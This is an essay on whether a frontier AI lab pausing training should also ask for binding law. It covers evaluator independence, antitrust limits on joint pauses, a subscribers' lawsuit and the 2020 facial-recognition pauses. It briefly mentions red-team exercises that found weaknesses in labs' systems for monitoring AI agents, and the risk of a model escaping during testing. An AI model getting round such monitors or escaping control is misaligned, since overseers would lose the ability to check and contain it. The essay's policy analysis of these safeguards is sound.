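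METR has close ties to the labs. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), METR began as a team inside a research centre run by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Its founder, Beth Barnes, came from DeepMind and OpenAI, and other staff have worked at Anthropic. Several of its funders belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI.

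Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with people from the labs. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people whose books she was checking would have to withdraw, and that METR would probably fail the same test.

Money is harder to trace. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a post by the writer Kevin Bass with nearly five million views. Bass claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund two philanthropic organizations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos did not check the claim. The head of Coefficient Giving replied that the shares had not gone to his organization.

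METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on its published list of supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which combine money from many donors. The companies do give METR a great deal of free access to their models. METR needs this access to test the models, and a lab could withdraw it.

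An evaluator friendly to Anthropic might mislead the public by going easy on Anthropic, or help protect Anthropic's market by being hard on its competitors. As long as Anthropic admits METR only to its own offices, METR can't be hard on anyone else. If a law made competitors admit METR too, they could reasonably worry about unfair reports and about their secrets. Under an approval law, a biased report could keep a rival's product off the market. Because these friendships matter much more when Anthropic makes a stronger request, its idea of assigning evaluators is useful. Its draft bill, however, would have let the lab choose its own evaluator, as thezvi objected.

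People can also judge METR by what it has published. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small, with questions too crude, to show much about the risk.

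METR's May review clearly shows that METR was willing to hurt Anthropic, but its report of 5 November does not. The November report found Anthropic speeding up while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. That embarrassed Anthropic as a safety company, but the company was preparing to sell shares, and investors might have liked to hear that its research was speeding up.

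Two exercises give no sign that METR favours Anthropic over a competitor, though this is a small sample. In March, METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, it announced that two people, one of them from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent systems and had also found new weaknesses. Neither exercise involved a small company or an open-weight developer, which would have more reason to worry about unfair treatment.

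### What have evaluators been allowed to see?

Even an evaluator without ties to the lab can be ineffective if the lab controls what it sees. In the September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. A law requiring every large developer to admit evaluators would fix this weakness, and asking for that law would still be a narrow request.

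In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. Later that week, Anthropic announced better terms than this suggested. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* added that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

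OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but found that they gave evaluators far less than employee-like access. The agreements were for brief pilots, the evaluators couldn't read the company's Slack messages, and nobody was checking whether OpenAI kept its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed thought it was retreating from Altman's promise.

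| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
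| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports, with redactions; remarks by staff only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests of alignment and selected models, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic's redactions also made METR's November report hard to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the true pace could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind that range.

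ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted the company had redacted "a lot". He said that the missing details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would also show other developers how to go faster. (He added that this review was separate from the embedded evaluators.) Both reasons may be true, but the same redactions that slow down a dangerous race also protect Anthropic's lead, which is awkward for a company that wants credit for openness.

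Accenture, the consulting company that is Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it. A rule could forbid contracts of this kind, which are easier to assess than METR's friendships.

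These details affect how much credit a narrow request deserves. The 84 percent in the earlier example assumed that only a tenth of self-interested labs would make one. If a lab can choose a friendly evaluator and cut the report, more of them will. Suppose a quarter would, while the estimate for sincere labs stays at 30 percent:

12/7 × 0.30/0.25 = 72/35

The chance that the lab is sincere is then 67 percent, barely above the 63 percent after the pause alone. The estimate should be closer to the original figure for a lab that accepts an evaluator someone else has chosen and lets that evaluator publish freely.

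### Do more people accept testing?

People who agree on little else about AI support independent testing. Axios reported that Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's plan, and Clark called it "excellent". This wouldn't reassure a startup much, since all four work for companies that could afford the reviews. Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter and the payments company Block, has also backed independent testing. He doesn't run a frontier lab, so he has less to gain from burdening small ones.

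The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is better evidence, because in it an administration that rejected a slowdown endorsed outside checks. CBS News reported in September that President Trump thought the industry already had enough regulation. But on 29 September he signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

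Meta's and Nvidia's signatures are especially informative, by Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers. In 2023 Meta's chief AI scientist accused the other labs of lobbying for regulatory capture. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and its chief executive has embraced open-weight models. Both companies would probably have fought a licensing law, so their signatures suggest that they didn't expect outside audits to let Anthropic or OpenAI take over the market.

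But the accord is voluntary, and a company risks little by signing something that nobody can enforce. Its signatories might have objected if a law had required the same audits, with fines and an auditor they hadn't chosen. The accord therefore shows that companies accept testing when each controls the terms, but not that they would accept it as a legal duty.

Approval also has more support than Sacks's remarks suggest. Before the midterm elections, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Freedom Bunker, the negotiators wanted to let the government block models it considered unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. In 2025, a question from Cruz had led Altman to call advance approval disastrous. After the elections, Representative Trahan was still pressing for independent experts to test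 leading models against safety standards.

The accord drew a different complaint from the one Sacks made about SB 53. Tom's Guide objected that the companies kept considerable control over what outsiders could see, which risks they could investigate and what they could tell the public. Its concern was that the checks might be too lenient on the companies that signed, and it did not suggest that they would crush anyone else. OpenAI's agreements in November bear out that concern. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's promise of employee-like access, which had gone further.

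## What does a lab give up by leaving binding rules out?

A lab that pauses and asks only for testing leaves its competitors free to go on training. The case for also asking for a law rests on three claims, each partly true: one lab's pause doesn't slow the others, the lab can end its pause whenever it likes, and a law would restrain that lab along with its rivals.

### How much danger does one lab's pause remove?

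In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument from June that one lab pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up. Felstead, who studies antitrust and AI policy, agrees that a lone pause would accomplish little. He notes that tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no lab paused. He suspects that each lab thinks it should keep going because it is more careful than its competitors.

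Suppose four labs are each training a model, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the next six weeks. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^4, or 3.9 percent. If one lab pauses, the chance falls to 3.0 percent. The pause removes about a quarter of the danger, which is a lot for one company to achieve.

But a lab that pauses voluntarily is probably more careful than the others, so its pause may reduce the total risk less than another lab's would. If its own risk was only 0.2 percent, the pause lowers the total from 3.2 to 3.0 percent, a reduction of about 6 percent.

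The example assumes that competitors carry on as before. They might instead speed up, because they see a chance to take the lead, or relax a little, because the leader is no longer pulling away. It's hard to tell which is more likely from the events of 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly responding to their own security failures when they paused training that summer.

A lone pause works much better against dangers that come from the lab itself. If Anthropic hasn't trained a model, nobody can steal its weights and it can't escape during a test. The November delay was partly meant to protect weights, so it could do some good even if every competitor ignored it.

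### Might the government act anyway?

A pause can also alarm officials enough that they act without being asked. Anthropic called for no binding rule when it withheld Mythos Preview in April, yet the White House soon began acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. But Axios attributed this to Anthropic's disclosure that the model could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. Anthropic might have caused similar alarm by publishing that finding and releasing the model anyway, though withholding the model probably made the warning more believable.

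Officials who act without a proposal from the lab may also do less than the lab wants. By June, President Trump had issued an executive order on AI, but Amodei thought it should go further and make testing compulsory, Axios reported. Or officials may do something the lab doesn't want at all. That same month, the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline.

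Without Anthropic's help, officials would have to design a rule for a technology that the labs understand much better than they do, though someone who worries about companies writing their own rules might be happy with that.

### Will the lab keep its pause?

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published but not legally binding safety commitments. According to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), the new version no longer commits Anthropic to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous work if the company believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

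This condition makes it difficult for a lab to pause repeatedly. Suppose it leads by four months, and each six-week pause shortens that lead by a month and a half. After two pauses it leads by one month, which it may no longer consider significant enough to allow another pause.

A company can do more than its policy requires. In the November essay, Amodei described Anthropic's latest steps as voluntary and said he hoped to formalize them over time. He also wrote that the company would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. But outsiders can't enforce that promise, and Anthropic's new shareholders may not want the company to keep it.

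Laws don't always last either. Virginia largely stopped its local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then allowed it again in 2022 with conditions. Still, the legislature had to vote on the change in public, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy in private. A voluntary pause is also easier to end, which is sometimes an advantage. If the danger turns out not to be real, the lab can resume training right away, but a mistaken law could stay in force for years.

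### Would the law restrain the lab too?

Most of what Amodei proposed in November would apply to Anthropic itself. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Anthropic would face these duties constantly because it is always training and using frontier models.

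The National reported that he also asked Congress to pass three bills that would tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. These bills would hurt Chinese developers, and probably chip companies such as Nvidia, but wouldn't slow Anthropic's training. A legislator could vote for the waiting period and against these bills.

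Even the waiting period would restrain Anthropic only as far as its final wording required. A lab that asks for a law usually gets to comment on drafts, and it can use those comments to lighten its own obligations, so legislators have good reason to get advice from others too. But this doesn't favour a lab that asks for no law, because that lab would have no new obligations.

### Why can't the labs agree to slow down?

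If one lab's pause isn't enough, the obvious alternative to a law is an agreement among labs to pause together, but that could be illegal in the United States.

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means the companies can't justify them. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example. In a joint pause, the labs would promise each other not to develop and release products, so a court might treat the pause as illegal per se.

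Arguing that they were protecting the public might not help the labs. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on members bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger people. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the society couldn't defend its ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI labs more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them. But a lab's lawyers couldn't rely on that.

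He applies the law to a scheme from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who proposed it in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops working on it and the other developers are told. They then stop developing similar models until everyone can meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

- If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is small, because there is no agreement.
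- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test would still halt another company's product.
- If the labs sign a contract with each other, a court could call it an illegal limit on output.

Felstead points out that a joint pause works best if the labs commit to it in writing, check on each other and punish anyone who cheats, but that these same features make it easy for a plaintiff to prove the labs had an agreement.

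A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused. Informal approval from the White House wouldn't protect it, since state attorneys general may sue even when the federal government chooses not to.

The labs have known about this problem for some time. In 2024 Anthropic asked federal regulators which kinds of safety coordination the law allows, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). The paper also lists milder forms of cooperation, such as testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and sharing computing power for safety research. These could help, but they wouldn't make anyone slow down.

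Felstead wrote in June that the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when their models crossed specified thresholds, though he thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon. Such a law would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. A lab that leaves binding rules out of its announcement therefore gives up the clearest lawful way to make its rivals slow down too.

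### When can competitors lobby together?

Companies have far more legal protection when they ask the government to restrain competition. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases.

In the first, decided in 1961, railroads had run a publicity campaign against the trucking industry. They helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads, and the truckers sued. The Court ruled for the railroads because the Sherman Act doesn't stop people from jointly asking for a law, even if they want it in order to hurt a competitor. In the second, decided in 1965, large coal companies and a miners' union had lobbied for a higher minimum wage at companies that sold coal to a federal agency. Smaller companies would have struggled to pay it. The Court held that joint lobbying is lawful "even though intended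 to eliminate competition".

That second case closely resembles the view that AI labs seek regulation to protect their market. If Anthropic and OpenAI asked Congress for a licensing law purely to put Cohere out of business, the request would still be legal. Antitrust law therefore can't settle whether a lab is trying to protect its market. Legislators have to work that out themselves, and they can refuse the request if they don't like the answer.

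The protection has limits, and three of them matter here.

Antitrust immunity for petitioning the government doesn't cover shams, in which a company uses a government procedure to harm a rival without caring about the outcome. In a 1972 case, truckers alleged that larger competitors had opposed nearly all their applications for operating rights, whatever the merits. If the United States licensed AI models, a lab that filed baseless objections to every rival's application could face a similar antitrust claim.

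Lobbying a private organization is also riskier than lobbying a government. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that holds electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit. Many governments adopted the association's electrical code as law, but in 1988 the Court held that the steel makers weren't protected, because the association was private. Labs that tried to influence an industry-funded standards body, like the one Hassabis proposed, might not be protected either.

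The most important legal limit on a pause comes from a 1990 Supreme Court case. About 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants at the city's expense, agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their pay, which it did within about two weeks. The Court held that the lawyers were free to ask for a raise together, but that their boycott was illegal per se, even though they were trying to change the law and may have deserved the money.

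If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to stop training until Congress passed a law, they would be in a similar position to those lawyers. They could argue that they wanted safety rather than higher pay, but it didn't help the lawyers to argue that better pay would mean better defence for the poor.

| What the labs do | How US antitrust law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| One lab pauses by itself | No agreement, so little risk |
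| One lab pauses by itself and asks Congress for a law | The same, and the request is protected |
| Several labs jointly ask for a law and keep training | Protected, even if they want to hurt competitors |
| Several labs agree to pause until Congress passes a law | Possibly illegal per se, like the lawyers' boycott |
| Several labs wait because a statute requires it | Lawful |

### What do the subscribers say in their lawsuit?

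On 18 September 2026, five days after Sacks dismissed antitrust law as an obstacle, people who pay for AI subscriptions sued four companies for agreeing to slow down.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini brought the case in the federal court for the Northern District of California, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported. They hope to represent paying customers across the country. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI made an illegal deal, mostly on 12 September, to slow AI development. Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less than if the companies had kept competing.

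In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the statement that AI company employees signed in July, which mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, but they do object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Fortune reported that they don't object to the labs asking Congress for rules or for an antitrust exemption, either.

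Even people who are suing Anthropic for slowing down accept both steps it took in November, when it delayed its own training and asked Congress for a law.

The hardest part of the case may be proving an agreement. Four executives can share an opinion without promising each other anything. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than similar behavior by competitors, since each might have made the same decision independently. The companies could also point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the week after that.

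But the plaintiffs can quote Altman's reply to Amodei, who had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between labs. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting. He may only have meant measures that each company can adopt alone, such as embedded evaluators, but a lawyer could make the remark sound worse.

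The case is still at an early stage, and the court doesn't seem to have ruled yet on whether anyone broke the law. According to Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in a filing on 27 October. The judge refused to let it separate, a procedural decision that Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

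### What happened to the facial recognition pauses of 2020?

The closest precedent for a company pausing and asking for a law comes from facial recognition software. By May 2020, researchers had found that several companies' software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Civil-liberties groups had been asking technology companies for years to stop selling facial recognition software to the police. That month, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States.

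Three companies announced pauses within four days, apparently without agreeing to. IBM went furthest by ending its sales of general-purpose facial recognition to anyone, but it asked for the least in the way of binding rules.

| Company | What it stopped | What it asked for | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | Offering general-purpose facial recognition | A national dialogue about police use, and audited tests for bias | Took a British government contract that included face matching |
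| Amazon, 10 June | Police use of its Rekognition software, for one year | Stronger regulation, which it hoped Congress would pass within the year | Extended the pause indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft, 11 June | Sales to US police departments until there was a national law | A national law grounded in human rights | Still restricting police use in 2024 |

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued for pairing a pause with a law. He said the country wouldn't be well served if every responsible company left the market to those that weren't prepared to take a stand. He was right that other companies would keep selling. Clearview AI, which had built its database from billions of photographs on the internet, and specialists such as NEC went on supplying the police.

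Civil-liberties groups welcomed the pauses but were suspicious of the requests for regulation. The American Civil Liberties Union said the threat from Amazon's software wouldn't disappear in a year, and wanted the company to support a moratorium for as long as the danger lasted. Its Northern California branch told Microsoft to stop promoting state bills that would legitimize police use of the technology. The campaign group Fight for the Future called Amazon's pause a publicity stunt and said the company wanted its own lawyers to help write the federal law.

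They had some evidence for this. In 2019 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said his staff were drafting facial recognition rules to offer to lawmakers. In March 2020 Washington state passed a law that set conditions on how the police could use facial recognition but didn't ban it. Microsoft supported the law and the state's ACLU opposed it. The law's sponsor in the state senate also worked at Microsoft.

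So the critics' main worry was that industry would write weak rules, and hardly anyone seems to have feared rules that would keep competitors out. This makes sense, because Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had little police business to protect. A permissive national law would have given them a respectable way into a market where specialists already had the customers. People who suspect AI labs today could learn from this that a company may want a law for what it permits. A federal AI law that set light duties and replaced stricter state laws might be worth a lot to Anthropic even if every startup could easily comply.

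Congress didn't pass a national law during Amazon's one-year pause or in the four years after it. The House of Representatives passed a police reform bill in June 2020 that would have limited facial recognition in body cameras, but the Senate didn't pass it. A bill for a federal moratorium also failed. Some cities acted after the pauses began, including Boston later in June 2020 and Portland, Oregon, that September. But in 2019, before any of the three pauses, San Francisco had banned city agencies from using the technology, so cities could act without the pauses.

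The voluntary pauses lasted surprisingly well. Amazon didn't resume sales to the police after the one year it had promised, although the US Justice Department disclosed in 2024 that the FBI had begun a project with Amazon's Rekognition software. Amazon denied relaxing its moratorium, which covered police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. Also in 2024, Microsoft barred US police departments from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's record is more awkward, because The Verge reported in 2023 that it had signed a contract worth about £55 million to work on Britain's national biometrics system. IBM said the work was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system wouldn't be used for mass surveillance.

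This is evidence against the claim that companies soon abandon voluntary pauses, but these companies gave up little by pausing. Smith said that Microsoft hadn't been selling facial recognition to US police departments anyway, so it could wait for Congress indefinitely. A lab that refused to train another model until Congress passed a law might go out of business first. Amodei's plan is more flexible, since Anthropic will begin pretraining in January if it is satisfied with its safety work, whether or not there is a law by then.

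Microsoft's promise also differs from the blackmail that Sacks warned against in September, in which labs would slow down only after getting the regulation they wanted. Microsoft stayed out of the market first and said it would enter only once there was a law, so the public would still get the pause even if Congress ignored the request.

### Could the lab ask later?

A lab that worries about seeming to protect its market could announce only the pause at first and ask for a law some months later. People would then have time to judge the pause by itself.

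The obvious loss is time. Amodei's June policy essay for Anthropic compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Felstead notes METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If the lab waits six months to ask for binding rules, and the law therefore arrives six months later, it will apply to models that can do tasks 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as long.

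However, a lab loses little by asking for binding rules later if the legislature wouldn't have used the time. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed lapses on 3 January 2027, five weeks after Amodei's November essay. He could have announced the delay on 30 November and published his principles in mid-January. His supporters would have lost a few weeks of discussion and drafting, but probably not a law.

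He would have lost some authority, though. Anthropic may have resumed pretraining by mid-January, and it's awkward to ask others to slow down when you have just gone back to training yourself. OpenAI had a similar problem in September, when it called for national rules twelve days after restarting its largest training run. Sinofsky objected that the companies could just stop, and a lab can answer that most easily while its own training is paused.

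A delay can also create suspicion. If a lab keeps quiet about a law in November and asks for one in January, critics will say it planned this all along and used the pause to make people more receptive. The lab could avoid that by announcing in November that it would publish proposals in January, but then critics would know a demand was coming and could react to it immediately.

### Could somebody else ask?

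The lab could instead leave the demand for binding rules to people who have nothing to sell, most naturally independent scientists. The International AI Safety Report, which Cravath describes as the largest global collaboration on AI safety, already reviews the capabilities and risks of AI systems. A legislator who doubts Anthropic might believe the report.

But outside scientists usually can't examine a model before its release, and they know only what the lab chooses to tell them about its training, so they would often be arguing from older evidence. Also, only the lab can tell Congress what rules it would accept. By Calvert's reasoning, it is informative when a company says it is willing to obey a rule that would hurt it.

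Smaller AI companies would be even better advocates for binding rules, since they are the companies such rules are suspected of harming, but most don't want to advocate for them. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, told NPR that people should be sceptical of any company that requests rules that would shield its own business. A leading lab could try to win such companies over by supporting exemptions or cheaper licences before it makes a proposal public, but that would take months and might fail.

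Legislators can demand binding rules themselves and then invite the lab to a hearing, where it can answer questions instead of making a pitch. The lab then has less control and might be asked to support a bill it considers useless. If it refuses, it will look as if it never wanted regulation. Being invited also doesn't remove the suspicion that the lab is protecting its market. Altman gave his most detailed account of licensing in 2023 because Senator Kennedy asked him for one, and critics still held it against him.

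Outsiders may also ask for much stronger measures than the lab had in mind. NPR reported that Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has called for the United States and China to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that people stay in control. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a state court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. The groups claim that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computers, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

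That lawsuit would be hard to describe as market protection, because an order would bind five of the largest companies but not Cohere or other small competitors. The order also wouldn't bind Chinese labs, which is one reason Amodei prefers a waiting period combined with export controls.

The worst outcome for a lab is to leave others to demand binding rules and then be caught helping them. The employees' petition in July was more persuasive than a company statement because its signers came from competing labs. To his credit, Altman was open about OpenAI's help with the wording, but people who had thought the petition was independent now had reason to wonder how much of it came from management. The subscribers' lawyers later cited it as an early sign of collusion.

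In the 1961 case, the railroads' publicity firm deliberately made its attacks on trucking look like the spontaneous opinions of independent citizens and civic groups. The Supreme Court disapproved of the deception but held that it didn't violate the Sherman Act. A lab that quietly drafted an open letter for scientists to sign probably wouldn't violate antitrust law either. But it would lose the benefit of the scientists' credibility once a journalist found the draft, so it would do better to disclose its help from the start.
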